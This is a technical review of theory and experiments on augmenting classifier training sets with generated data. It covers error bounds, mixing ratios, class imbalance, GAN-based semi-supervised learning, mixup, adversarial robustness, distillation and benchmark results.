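No theorem gives a ratio of generated to real data that works in every setting. General-purpose error bounds are lowest with either no generated data or an unlimited amount, depending on how close the generator is to the true distribution. A bound for kernel regression is lowest at a moderate amount, which grows more slowly than the number of real examples. When one class is rare, the usual rule of generating enough samples to equalise the classes can give far too few or do harm.

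### Algorithmic stability

Most of these results use algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model depends on any single training example. A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one example never changes the model's loss on any input by more than β. Suppose a model predicts the average of N training labels, all between 0 and 1, and its loss is the absolute error. Replacing one label moves the prediction by at most 1/N, so β is 1/N. A rule that copies the label of the nearest example has a β of 1 under the 0-1 loss, because replacing one example can make a right answer wrong and change the loss from 0 to 1.

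Stability limits overfitting. Replacing one training example with a fresh one and retraining changes the loss on the original example by at most β. The retrained model was not trained on that example, so on average the loss on new examples exceeds the loss on training examples by at most β.

A guarantee for almost every training set, and not only on average, also has to allow for luck in the draw. Zheng and colleagues start from a theorem of this kind for N independent real examples. Leaving out constants and the factors that set the level of confidence, it limits the generalisation gap to

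β log N + M/√N,

where M is the largest possible loss.

### The bound of Zheng, Wu and Li

Generated samples break the theorem's assumptions because they come from the wrong distribution and depend on the real examples. Zheng and colleagues proved a replacement that measures the generator's error by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any event. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With n real examples, m generated samples and w = m/(n + m), the gap is at most the sum of four terms, again without constants and confidence factors.

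| Term | What it measures | As m grows |
|---|---|---|
| w M × TV | The generator's distance from the true distribution | Rises to M × TV |
| M/√(n + m) | Luck in a finite sample | Falls to zero |
| β [(1 − w)√m + log(n + m)] | Sensitivity of the downstream model to single examples | Falls to zero if training is stable enough |
| (1 − w) M T log n | Sensitivity of the generator to single real examples | Falls to zero |

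In the last term, T is the most that replacing one real example can change the distribution of the whole generated set, measured by total variation. T is large for a generator that copies its training points.

Unlimited generated samples remove every term except the first. As n grows, generated data can therefore make the gap shrink at a faster rate only if the generator's total variation (TV) distance from the real distribution shrinks faster than the gap would without generated data.

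Zheng and colleagues worked out two cases, and adding generated data did not make the error bound shrink at a faster rate in either. In one case, the inputs of two classes scatter around the means μ and −μ, the classifier estimates μ by averaging, and the generator fits a Gaussian to each class. The generator estimates the same means from the same n examples, so its error shrinks only about as fast as the classifier's. The bound shrinks as log n/√n both with no generated data and with the most efficient amount.

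In the other case, a GAN supplies samples to a neural network. The error bound shrinks as 1/√n without these samples, but only as (log n/n)^(1/4) with them. At n = 10,000 these factors are 0.01 and 0.17. The slower rate relies on an upper bound for the GAN's error, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether their bound is tight, so the rate may be slow only because of how the proof works.

The remaining gain is a constant factor. In the Gaussian case with n fixed, the gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Removing a fixed fraction of it therefore makes a visible difference when there are few examples and many dimensions, but little difference when data is plentiful, because the gap is already small.

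However, a smaller gap between training loss and loss on new data does not always mean a better classifier. Suppose there are ten real examples in 100 dimensions, five from each class. With the loss that Zheng and colleagues use, the expected training loss is 45 and the expected loss on new data is 55. The generator centres its samples on the averages of the real examples, so adding an unlimited number of them does not change the estimate of μ, and the classifier stays the same. The loss on new data therefore stays at 55, but the training loss rises to 55 because the generated samples are as spread out as real ones, which closes the average gap. A theorem about the gap therefore cannot by itself explain why generated images raised test accuracy in some of their experiments.

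### From the gap to the excess risk

Kua and Song address this by bounding the excess risk instead of the gap. Their bound has the same four terms, with the first doubled to 2w M × TV, plus a fifth term, the average training loss on the enlarged set. The fifth term is zero under the 0-1 loss if the network classifies every training example correctly.

For any one rule, the risk on the mixture differs from the risk on real data by at most w M × TV. This amount is doubled because the mixture can make a poor rule look that much better than it is and the best rule look that much worse.

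This term can be exact, as the toy problem shows, in which the probability of the label +1 jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at zero. Suppose a generator is right everywhere except between 0 and 0.3, where it labels 40 per cent of samples +1 instead of 80 per cent. That band holds 15 per cent of the inputs, so the TV is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. Once w passes 0.75, most labels in the band are −1, so the best cut-off for the mixture moves to 0.3 and the excess risk is 0.09. The term 2w × 0.06 is also 0.09 at w = 0.75. At w = 0.5, the term is 0.06, but the best cut-off is still at zero and the generator's error adds no excess risk.

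The other terms are much looser. Nobody knows a useful β for a deep network under the 0-1 loss, and the only safe value is 1. With 100 real and 100 generated examples, the third term alone is then about 10, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. Kua and Song note that bounds of this type are often vacuous for deep networks, and they use theirs to interpret trends rather than to predict accuracy.

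Whatever the values of these terms, the gain cannot exceed the excess risk of the model trained on real data alone, and so cannot exceed that model's error rate. Among the four networks that Kua and Song trained on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had an error rate of 5.15 per cent with real data alone and a vision transformer had 14.56 per cent, so they could gain at most that many percentage points. The true limits are lower, because no network of either type is likely to reach zero error.

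### None, or as much as possible

If we ignore stability, the generator's dependence on the real data and the training loss, and set M and the constants to 1, the bound on the excess risk becomes

1/√(n + m) + 2w × TV.

Generated data can reduce the first part by at most 1/√n, so the bound improves only if the TV distance is small compared with 1/√n, which is about 0.0045 for n = 50,000 and 0.045 for n = 500. A less accurate generator can therefore improve the bound when the data set is small, but a generator fitted to 500 examples will usually be further from the true distribution. The table shows the simplified bound for n = 500.

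| Generated samples per real one | w | TV = 0.01 | TV = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

The bound is lowest with unlimited samples for the better generator and with no samples for the worse one, so an intermediate amount is never best. Shidani and colleagues show that classical bounds behave this way in general when generated data is simply pooled with real data. They point out that this does not match experience, where a moderate amount often works best.

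The mismatch arises because these bounds include a penalty for the generator's error that is proportional to w. In mean estimation, the squared bias grows only as w², so a small share of generated data adds almost no error.

The TV of real generators is also far above the threshold. The best possible detector, shown equal numbers of real and generated examples, is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. The detector that Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was right more than 98 per cent of the time. If they tested it on equal numbers of real and generated images, the TV is at least 0.96, more than 200 times the threshold for 50,000 images. Yet other diffusion samples raised the accuracy of one of Kua and Song's vision transformers on the same data set by almost eight percentage points.

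This is not a contradiction, because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be. A model with an error of 5 per cent might have an upper bound of 30 per cent, while a better model with an error of 4 per cent might have one of 40 per cent. Kua and Song accept that comparing two upper bounds does not establish which classifier is better.

### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation is an especially harsh measure for data on a low-dimensional surface. Suppose the real inputs lie along the line y = 0 and the generated ones along y = 0.01, with the same distribution of x. The event "y is exactly 0" has probability 1 under the real distribution and 0 under the generated one, so the total variation is 1. It is still 1 if the generated line moves to y = 0.0001.

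The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the samples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Here it is 0.01, and it falls to 0.0001 when the line moves closer. The TV can also be small when the Wasserstein distance is large. If 99 per cent of samples are perfect and the rest are misplaced by 100 units, the TV is at most 0.01 but the Wasserstein distance can be 1.

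With a TV of 1, the first term of Kua and Song's bound is 2w under the 0-1 loss. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, this term is 1, so the bound would hold even if every prediction were wrong. At this TV, the bound is lowest with no generated data, and improving the generator makes no difference unless its samples land exactly on the surface. Real measurements contain some noise, which makes this problem less severe. If both lines had Gaussian scatter of 0.1 in the y direction, the TV would be only 0.04.

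Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, prove a bound based on the Wasserstein distance. For any fixed classifier, the risk on the mixture differs from the risk on real data by at most

w L Σ (share of class y) × (Wasserstein distance for class y).

Here L is the greatest rate at which the loss can change as the input moves. The limit follows because moving a sample by a distance t changes its loss by at most Lt. With w = 0.8, L = 5 and a distance of 0.01 in every class, the limit is 0.04.

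This better result holds only under the condition on L. The 0-1 loss jumps at the boundary between classes, so it has no finite L, and the theorem applies only to smoother losses. L also depends on the downstream model, and a network whose output changes steeply can have an L so large that the bound is useless even for a good generator. Training with added noise flattens the model's output, which should also make the model less sensitive to small errors in generated samples.

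The Wasserstein distance also requires a sensible measure of the distance between two inputs. Shidani and colleagues discuss medical tables that mix ages, test results and categories such as sex, where an arbitrary choice of scale can dominate the distance. Total variation needs no such choice, but it is very hard to estimate when there are many columns. They suggest measuring the Wasserstein distance in a learned representation, or using a different measure. However, Abeykoon and colleagues found that the GAN with the smaller Wasserstein distances did not necessarily improve classification more.

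### Pulling a regression towards the generator

To obtain a finite best amount, Shidani and colleagues leave out the randomness of the generated samples and treat the generator as a fixed target. In their kernel regression, the fitted function f minimises

(1 − w) × (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + w ‖f − g‖²,

where g is the relation between inputs and labels according to the generator. The size ‖·‖ comes from the kernel and counts rough functions as large. If g is zero, this is ordinary kernel ridge regression. Otherwise it works like the made-up data point that pulled a slope towards c, with a whole function in place of c.

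The method splits f into components, from smooth to rough, each with a number μ that is larger for smoother components. With plentiful data, a share μ/(μ + λ) of each component comes from the real data and the rest from the generator, where λ = w/(1 − w) is the mixing ratio. The generator fills in the fine detail that a small data set cannot determine. With one generated sample for every four real ones, λ is 0.25, so a smooth component with μ = 1 comes 80 per cent from the real data, and a rough one with μ = 0.01 comes 96 per cent from the generator.

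Let D measure how far g is from the true function, and σ² the variance of the label noise. Ignoring constants, the error is at most

(D + σ²)/(nλ²) + λ^(2 − 1/(4r)) D,

where r is larger for smoother kernels. The first part falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the bound is U-shaped. With D = σ² = 1, n = 100 and r = 2, it is 0.55 at λ = 0.2, reaches a minimum of 0.30 near λ = 0.37, and is 1.02 at λ = 1.

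The best number of generated samples is roughly proportional to

(1 + σ²/D)^(1/4) × n^(3/4),

with exponents that depend slightly on r. Ten times as much real data calls for about 5.6 times as many generated samples, so the best mixing ratio falls by about 44 per cent. Noisier labels or a better generator raise the ratio, but only slowly. If the noise is much larger than D, a generator ten times closer to the truth raises it by a factor of about 1.8.

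Two features of the model limit what one can conclude from the curve. First, it contains no other regulariser, so the bound becomes infinite when λ is zero. Part of the apparent benefit of generated data therefore comes from having any penalty at all, since setting g to zero also gives a U-shaped curve. By this bound, the generator does better than plain ridge regression only if g is closer to the true function than zero is. Second, the derivation treats g as fixed in advance, whereas in closed-set augmentation g inherits the errors in the real labels.

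The theory is also only loosely linked to actual samples. Training on unlimited generated samples penalises the average squared difference between f and g, and this penalty is not specifically heavier on rough components. With λ = 0.25 and plentiful data, every component would be 80 per cent real data. Shidani and colleagues justify exchanging the two penalties by assuming that μ never falls below some positive level, but their theorem assumes that μ shrinks towards zero.

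The predicted ratio also depends on the units of measurement. When Shidani and colleagues tested the theory on brain scans, the formula gave 1.958 on the original pixel scale, close to the observed best ratio of 2, but 0.12 after the usual rescaling to unit variance. Rescaling the pixels should not change how many samples to add, so the close match on the original scale is weak evidence for the theory. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They advise adding one or two generated samples per real one when the generator is good.

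### The role of intrinsic dimension

A second theorem by Shidani and colleagues covers other models, provided that neither the model nor the loss changes too steeply. Ignoring constants, it bounds the excess risk by

w ξ W + (1 − w) L^(2d/(d + 2)) Δ^(2/(d + 2)).

Here W is a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances, and ξ reflects how quickly the loss can change. L is now the model's own maximum steepness, and d is the intrinsic dimension of the real data. Δ is the sum of three terms, proportional to the lowest achievable risk divided by w, to 1/(wn), and to W. Adding more generated data makes the model more stable, which reduces Δ, but it also increases the effect of the generator's error. If the generator is perfect, W is zero and the bound is lowest at w = 1.

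The dimension d matters because stability concerns the loss at every input, while training controls only an average. If two models of limited steepness differ at one input, they must also differ throughout a small ball around it. The share of the data in that ball scales as the ball's radius to the power d. So when d is large, the models can differ a lot at one input even if their average difference is tiny.

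As a result, the guarantee improves very slowly for complicated data. Even with a perfect generator, a lowest achievable risk of zero and a fixed w, halving the second term takes four times as many real examples when d = 2 and 65,536 times as many when d = 30. The number of recorded coordinates does not appear in the exponents, so storing the same images at a higher resolution would not slow the rate. Samples just off the surface loosen the guarantee only slightly, because W stays small. In both respects, the theorem suits low-dimensional data better than the bounds based on total variation do. The theorem holds only when n is large enough and both W and the lowest achievable risk are small enough, but it gives no numerical thresholds.

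### Adding samples only to a rare class

Practitioners often generate samples only for a rare class, such as patients with an unusual disease. Class imbalance motivated Abeykoon and colleagues, but their theorem does not cover this practice because their mixture keeps the original class proportions.

Let the common class have n₀ real examples and the rare class n₁. Full balancing means adding m = n₀ − n₁ generated samples to the rare class. The usual aim is a low balanced loss, in which each class counts for half. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) shows that with perfect samples and unlimited data, adding samples has the same effect as giving the rare examples more weight in the loss. With an imperfect generator, full balancing increases the balanced loss by at most twice the generator's error, which is similar to Kua and Song's bound.

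Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, study the right amount more closely. They identify two forces that pull the fitted model away from the balanced optimum:

total pull = (share of the common class − 1/2) × (pull of the imbalance) + w × (pull of the generator's error).

Each pull has a direction in the space of model parameters. Full balancing removes the first pull and leaves the second. If the two pulls lie along the same line, a different m can make them cancel.

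In one of Ma and Zhang's examples, the common class is centred at 0 and the rare class at 1, both with a variance of 1, but the generator centres its samples at 1/2. A second coordinate is pure noise. The model is a line through the origin, fitted by squared loss to labels of 0 and 1. The best slope for the balanced loss is 1/3. The results below are for n₀ = 1,000, n₁ = 100 and no random scatter in the estimates.

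| Generated samples | Fitted slope | Excess balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.094 |
| 900 (full balancing) | 0.237 | 0.014 |
| 3,600 | 0.333 | 0 |
| No limit | 0.400 | 0.007 |

The right amount is four times what full balancing would add. The generated samples lie too close to the common class, so each raises the slope less than a real example would. With full balancing, collecting more real data would not remove the error if the generator stayed equally wrong.

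This cancellation depends on the direction of the generator's error. If the rare class is centred at (1, 0) and the generator at (1, 1), the generator's error is at right angles to the error from the imbalance, so no choice of m makes the two cancel. Some error remains as long as the generated share of the training set does not shrink to zero.

In other problems, class imbalance does not change which model is best, a condition Ma and Zhang call local symmetry. Suppose the two classes are centred at μ and −μ with the same noise, and the model fits a line through the origin to labels of 1/2 and −1/2 by squared loss. The classes are mirror images, so any given line has the same expected loss on both. Changing the class shares therefore does not change the best line, even with 2,000 examples in one class and 100 in the other. Samples from an imperfect generator can then only add error. Ma and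 Zhang prove that the excess loss shrinks as 1/n₀ when m is small enough, but remains at least of the order of the generator's squared error when m is comparable to n₀ or larger.

Full balancing is essentially the best choice if the generator's error is much smaller than 1/√n₀. Ma and Zhang consider an error that small generally unattainable for a generator trained on the same data. Since nobody knows the direction of the errors in advance, they recommend trying several multiples of n₀ − n₁ and choosing the one with the lowest balanced loss in cross-validation.

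Sometimes only the ranking of the examples matters, as when a hospital wants to examine the most suspicious cases first. In the table above, every slope is positive, so all four models rank the inputs identically and the generated samples don't change the ranking. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* proves a more general result for measures such as the AUROC, the probability that a random rare example scores higher than a random common one. If the model class contains the right scoring rule, the ranking learned from real data alone approaches the best one as the dataset grows, at the best possible rate apart from factors that depend on the dimension.

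Suppose the rare class makes up 5 per cent of cases, and a certain test result is three times as likely in that class. A patient with this result has a 14 per cent probability of belonging to the rare class, but after full balancing the model would put it at 75 per cent. For a patient with an uninformative result, the estimate would rise from 5 to 50 per cent. Balancing leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, and lowering the decision threshold from 50 to 5 per cent without balancing would lead to the same decisions.

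Augmentation can improve the ranking itself when the model class is too restricted to contain the right rule. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation fits best where most of the examples lie, and adding rare examples shifts the fit toward them. The improvement need not grow steadily with the number of generated samples, and it disappears if the generator is too inaccurate. Giving the real rare examples more weight would also shift the fit, without a generator.

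## Can samples that look nothing like real data help?

Generated samples that look unrealistic can still help if their labels suit them, or if the training loss treats them as fakes rather than as examples of a real class. Researchers have used such samples in semi-supervised learning, training on blended images, defending classifiers against tampering, and copying a large model into a small one. More realistic samples still work better in the last two cases.

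### Fakes that mark the gaps between classes

In semi-supervised learning, only a few of the real examples have labels. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, studied a method in which the GAN's discriminator, the network that tells real from generated, is also the classifier. It has K real classes and one extra class for fakes. Training maximises the sum of three averages:

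- log P(correct class, given that x is real), over the labelled examples
- log P(x is real), over the unlabelled examples
- log P(x is fake), over the generated samples.

A generated sample therefore never serves as an example of a cat or a dog. The network computes a list of features for each input, and the score of each real class is a weighted sum of those features. The fake class always has a score of zero. Each class's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

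Dai and colleagues proved that a perfect generator adds nothing here if the network can represent any function. When generated samples have exactly the real distribution, the last two averages are highest if P(fake) is 1/2 everywhere. Any classifier can achieve this without changing how it divides inputs among the real classes. Suppose the exponentials of its cat and dog scores at some input are 6 and 2. Rescaling them to 0.75 and 0.25 makes them sum to 1, which equals the exponential of zero, so P(fake) becomes 1/2. Cat is still three times as likely as dog. A classifier that fits the labelled examples but puts its boundaries in the wrong places elsewhere can therefore do as well on this objective as a good one.

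"Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN" recommends a complement generator, whose samples fill the space around and between the classes but avoid the classes themselves. Suppose the classifier mistakes a real cat for a dog. Its dog score is positive for that cat, say 1, and also for some correctly labelled dog, say 2. Scores are weighted sums of features, so the dog score halfway between the two in feature space is 1.5. But if a generated sample lies there, the classifier can label it fake only if every class score is below zero. A classifier that labels all the real and generated training data correctly therefore cannot make this mistake, and its boundary between cats and dogs must run through the gap between them.

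The proof needs strong assumptions. The dense regions of different classes must not touch in feature space, and each must contain a labelled example. The classifier must also classify every labelled and generated example correctly, and give at least one class a positive score at every unlabelled example. This last condition is stricter than requiring the classifier to classify the example as real. With two classes and a score of −0.2 for each, the exponentials sum to 1.64, so the classifier classifies the input as real although neither score is positive. In the toy problem with inputs between −1 and 1, both labels occur at every input, so there is no gap between the classes to fill.

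Dai and colleagues trained a generator to produce varied images whose average features matched those of real ones. On some data sets, they also penalised the generator for images that a separate density model rated as likely. The table compares their best results with those from their own version of feature matching, an earlier method that only matches the average features.

| Data set | Labelled examples | Feature matching, error | Best version, error |
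|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.85% | 0.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 6.83% | 4.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 16.14% | 14.41% |

These were leading results in 2017 for networks of that size, but they are weak evidence that unrealistic samples are better. Most of the gain came from making the samples more varied, which alone reduced the error on SVHN from 6.83 to 4.63 per cent. Penalising realistic images made almost no difference on SVHN, because the generated images were already unrealistic, and the researchers did not try it on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, where the generated digits looked real, the penalty reduced errors from 85 to 79.5 in 10,000, but the count varied by about ten from run to run.

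### Does the generator have to be bad?

Liu and Xiang (2020), in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?*, showed that the argument against a perfect generator applies to any fixed generator. Suppose real data are three times as dense as generated samples at the input where the exponentials were 6 and 2. The best P(fake) there is 1/4, and rescaling the exponentials to 2.25 and 0.75 achieves it while keeping cat three times as likely as dog. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a bad generator. If the network is unrestricted, no generator can rule out a wrong boundary in this way, so any benefit must come from how the features of real and generated inputs are related, as in the halfway argument.

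That argument also works without a full complement generator. It needs only one generated sample between the misclassified cat and a labelled dog, and Liu and Xiang expect an ordinary imperfect generator to supply it. It is harder to drop the requirement that every separate piece of each class contain a labelled point. Liu and Xiang tested this with points in three separate discs, two of which belonged to the same class. When only one of those two contained a labelled point, the other was classified unpredictably.

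*Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the method of Dai and colleagues with Triple-GAN, using the same classifier and generator architectures for both. Triple-GAN is designed to generate realistic images, which it adds to the classifier's training set as examples of the real classes.

| Data set and number of labels | Unrealistic fakes, accuracy | Realistic labelled samples, accuracy |
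|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50 | 96.24% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, 100 | 99.17% | 99.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 77.58% | 81.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 81.36% | 81.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 82.89% | 82.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8,000 | 85.47% | 85.37% |

Realistic samples did better when labels were scarce. With 20 labelled digits, Triple-GAN reached 95.93 per cent accuracy, against 68.12 for the unrealistic fakes, but only when the researchers picked representative digits by hand. With random digits it reached 76.78 per cent. With more labels, the unrealistic fakes were ahead by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Realism may not explain Triple-GAN's advantage, because it also assigns provisional labels to unlabelled images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is what helps.

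In both methods, the unlabelled real images supply information that the labelled set lacks. The fakes help the classifier use that information, so the gains are weak evidence about closed-set augmentation, where every real example already has a label.

### Blended images with blended labels

Mixup, which blends random pairs of real examples and their labels, needs no unlabelled data. Each new example is

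x′ = t xᵢ + (1 − t) xⱼ, y′ = t yᵢ + (1 − t) yⱼ,

where t is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. With t = 0.7, a photograph of a cat might have a faint dog superimposed on it, and the label would be 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. SMOTE also interpolates, but only between neighbours in the same class, so its samples usually look more natural.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved that mixup is equivalent to pulling every input and label part of the way towards the average, then adding random noise to both. If the mixing weight t is uniform between 0 and 1, the example with the larger share has an average share of 0.75, so each example moves a quarter of the way. For the labels, this is label smoothing, which with ten equally common classes lowers the correct class's label from 1 to 0.775 and raises each of the others from 0 to 0.025.

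Unlike ordinary injected noise, this noise comes from other training examples. It is largest in the directions where the data vary most, and if all the data lay in a flat subspace, it would never leave that subspace. The noise in the label also matches the noise in the input, so the unrealistic inputs do no harm in the earlier ten-point example. There, noise in the inputs alone flattened the slope from 2 to 1.6. If the inputs and labels both average zero, blending with a uniform t multiplies the averages of x² and xy by the same factor, 2/3, so the slope stays at 2. If each blend instead kept the label of the example with the larger share, the average of xy would fall by only a quarter and the slope would rise to 2.25.

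For nonlinear models, Carratino and colleagues used a Taylor expansion like Bishop's to find the approximate penalty. Under squared loss, its main term is the average of

½‖∇f(x) − J‖²,

with more weight on directions in which the noise is larger. J is close to the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, with an adjustment for each example. Noise injection pulls the model's gradient towards zero, whereas mixup pulls it towards J. A second term involves the model's curvature, as in Bishop's derivation.

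If mixup trains a model on shrunken inputs and labels, it should help to shrink each test input in the same way and then undo the shrinking in the model's output. On ImageNet, with one common setting of mixup, this correction raised accuracy only from 77.66 to 77.80 per cent, but it reduced the calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.071 to 0.028. On corrupted images, it made most measures worse.

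*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) derives a simpler penalty. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so labelling a blend 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog gives the same average loss as labelling it cat 70% of the time and dog 30% of the time. One can therefore treat mixup as a kind of input noise with ordinary labels. The expansion again gives penalties on the first and second derivatives, and *MixupE* (2022) extends the expansion to higher derivatives.

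For logistic regression and similar models, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the generalisation gap that depends on how many directions the data vary in rather than on the number of recorded coordinates. If 3,072 coordinates varied in only 30 directions, the bound's main term would be about ten times smaller than the one for ridge regression. The result suits data in a flat subspace better than data on a curved surface, because a surface of dimension d can extend in far more than d directions. The simplified penalty is also only a rough guide. For linear regression it would shrink the slope, but the exact calculation shows that mixup does not change it.

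### Training against small perturbations

An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering each pixel too slightly for anyone to notice. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under attack.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for some models, mixup gives a degree of protection against small attacks. Yet it has not improved adversarial training, according to *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). The paper suggests that blended images stay too close to the originals. Using the features of a standard image network, the researchers looked for each mixup image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other mixup images.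 It was a training image 90 per cent of the time.

Gowal and colleagues then tried a very crude generator. They fitted a Gaussian to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in each class and drew 100,000 samples from each Gaussian. The samples were extremely blurred, but training on them with w = 0.2 raised robust accuracy from 54.44 to 55.37 per cent against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Ten networks trained without the samples varied by about 0.4 percentage points, so the gain is small but probably real. Every w they tried between 0.1 and 0.5 improved robust accuracy.

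To explain this, they worked out when training on generated samples alone would give as robust a classifier as training on the true distribution. An ordinary classifier labels the samples, and it must be right on every realistic image. If the network being trained has limited capacity, the generator must also match the true distribution. If its capacity is unlimited, two weaker conditions are enough:

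- The generator has some chance of producing a sample in every region of realistic images.
- It never produces a slightly altered version of a realistic image to which the labelling classifier gives a different label from the original.

A network with unlimited capacity can fit both the blurs and the realistic images, but in a smaller network, fitting one leaves less capacity for the other. Gowal and colleagues tested this using GAN images in place of real data. They trained networks on 99 per cent Gaussian blurs and 1 per cent GAN images, and varied how many of the ten classes the GAN images covered. Covering more classes helped large networks much more than small ones. With all ten classes, the largest network was 17 percentage points ahead of the smallest.

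These conditions explain how a network can tolerate blurs, but not why blurs improve one that already trains on real images. Blurs plausibly help because the network must also keep its output constant under small changes to each blur, which smooths it in regions without real images. The blurs also carry information about their class, since each Gaussian preserves the class's average image and the way its pixels vary together.

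More realistic samples worked much better. The table gives the results for the same network with a million samples from each generator.

| Source of samples | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| Variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
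| Diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The diffusion model gave the best result, although its distance was slightly worse than StyleGAN2's. Gowal and colleagues found some signs that StyleGAN2 had memorised training images. Training on the diffusion model's images alone even gave a more robust network than training on the real images alone. A larger network, trained for longer with 100 million diffusion samples, reached 66.10 per cent, compared with 57.14 per cent for the best earlier result without outside data. Later diffusion models raised robustness further, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

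### Labels from a stronger model

In model compression, a large model (the teacher) labels artificial inputs, and a small model (the student) trains on them. The teacher is often an ensemble, a group of models whose averaged predictions tend to be accurate but slow to compute.

The toy problem shows why the inputs can be crude. Suppose the teacher has learned a cut-off of 0.05. Real labels on either side of it are misleading a fifth of the time, but the teacher always predicts −1 below it and +1 above it. With 1,000 inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the student can place its cut-off within about 0.002 of the teacher's, even if real inputs are distributed quite differently. Inputs that all lay below −0.5 would be labelled just as consistently, but they would not help the student locate the cut-off, because the teacher would label them all −1.

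The student inherits the teacher's error, which here is a cut-off 0.05 too high. The student can gain even if the teacher was trained only on the same real data, because the teacher may have learned more from that data than the student could by itself. In some experiments, shallow networks trained to imitate deep ones became as accurate as the deep networks, but the same shallow networks did worse when trained on the original labels.

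When data has many coordinates, crudely generated inputs can easily miss the regions where real examples lie. Suppose 20 yes-or-no inputs always agree with one another in real data. Choosing each at random gives a realistic combination only about once in 500,000 attempts, so almost all of the student's training is on cases that never arise. When Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression in 2006, they compared random inputs, samples from a naive Bayes model (which builds on distributions with independent coordinates) and recombinations of neighbouring examples. *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020) still uses their neighbour-based method, MUNGE, as a standard of comparison for newer generators, and describes MUNGE's samples as intended to resemble the real distribution of inputs.

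*Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) compressed an ensemble trained on handwritten digits into a single network with a tenth of the hidden units. The smaller network was trained on real digits, samples from a neural density model, or pure Gaussian noise. Noise did significantly worse than the other two with both losses tested, whether the training set was large or small. Good labels therefore did not make up for inputs that look nothing like real data.

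A teacher's labels are also more informative when they give its predicted probabilities instead of just the most likely class. In the toy problem, the true probability of +1 at x = 0.1 is 0.8. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 real labels at that input, whereas a good teacher can supply it in a single label. If the teacher gives only the class +1, the student can still learn where the cut-off lies but not how uncertain the answer is.

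The labels do not have to be perfect. Gowal and colleagues repeated their experiment with a labelling classifier that was right on only 74 per cent of real test images. Adding a million diffusion samples labelled by this classifier still raised robust accuracy from 54.44 to 58.15 per cent, though more accurate classifiers gave better results. A teacher's mistakes are harder to rule out on inputs unlike those it trained on. *Learning Student Networks in the Wild* (2021) treats a teacher's labels on images from outside sources as noisy, and trains a correction for them together with the student.

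## What do controlled experiments show?

Adding generated images to a training set can raise a classifier's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even when the generator was trained only on that set. It can also lower accuracy. The largest gains occur in networks that do badly when trained on the real images alone, and simple transformations of those images often produce a good part of the same improvement. Many published gains could also come from longer training or from generators that learned from outside data.

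### Which classifiers gain

Kua and Song ran the broadest test without outside data. They combined six image data sets with four generators and four classifiers, trained every model from scratch, and added between 0.2 and 8 generated images per real one. The generators were a VAE, two diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE) and a flow-matching model. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the newer ConvNeXt-V2, and two transformers, the standard vision transformer (ViT) and Swin-T, which restricts attention to small windows of the image.

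The table shows test accuracy in per cent with real images alone, then with eight VP-SDE images per real one. Each figure is an average over three training runs of the classifier.

| Data set | ConvNeXt-V2 | ViT | Swin-T | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.52 → 91.94 | 85.44 → 92.73 | 87.67 → 93.12 | 94.85 → 94.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.92 → 66.41 | 58.69 → 72.02 | 58.66 → 71.73 | 76.66 → 76.25 |
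| Fashion-MNIST | 92.47 → 93.55 | 93.72 → 94.10 | 92.90 → 93.88 | 95.07 → 94.62 |
| MNIST | 99.17 → 98.98 | 99.01 → 99.21 | 99.16 → 98.98 | 99.58 → 99.10 |
| DermaMNIST | 74.13 → 72.80 | 77.64 → 75.66 | 77.34 → 75.43 | 78.35 → 82.83 |

On five data sets, ResNet-18 was the most accurate network before augmentation, but its accuracy fell after augmentation on four of them. On a sixth, BloodMNIST, the other three networks gained 0.5 to 1.1 points, while ResNet-18 stayed between 98.7 and 98.9 per cent at every ratio.

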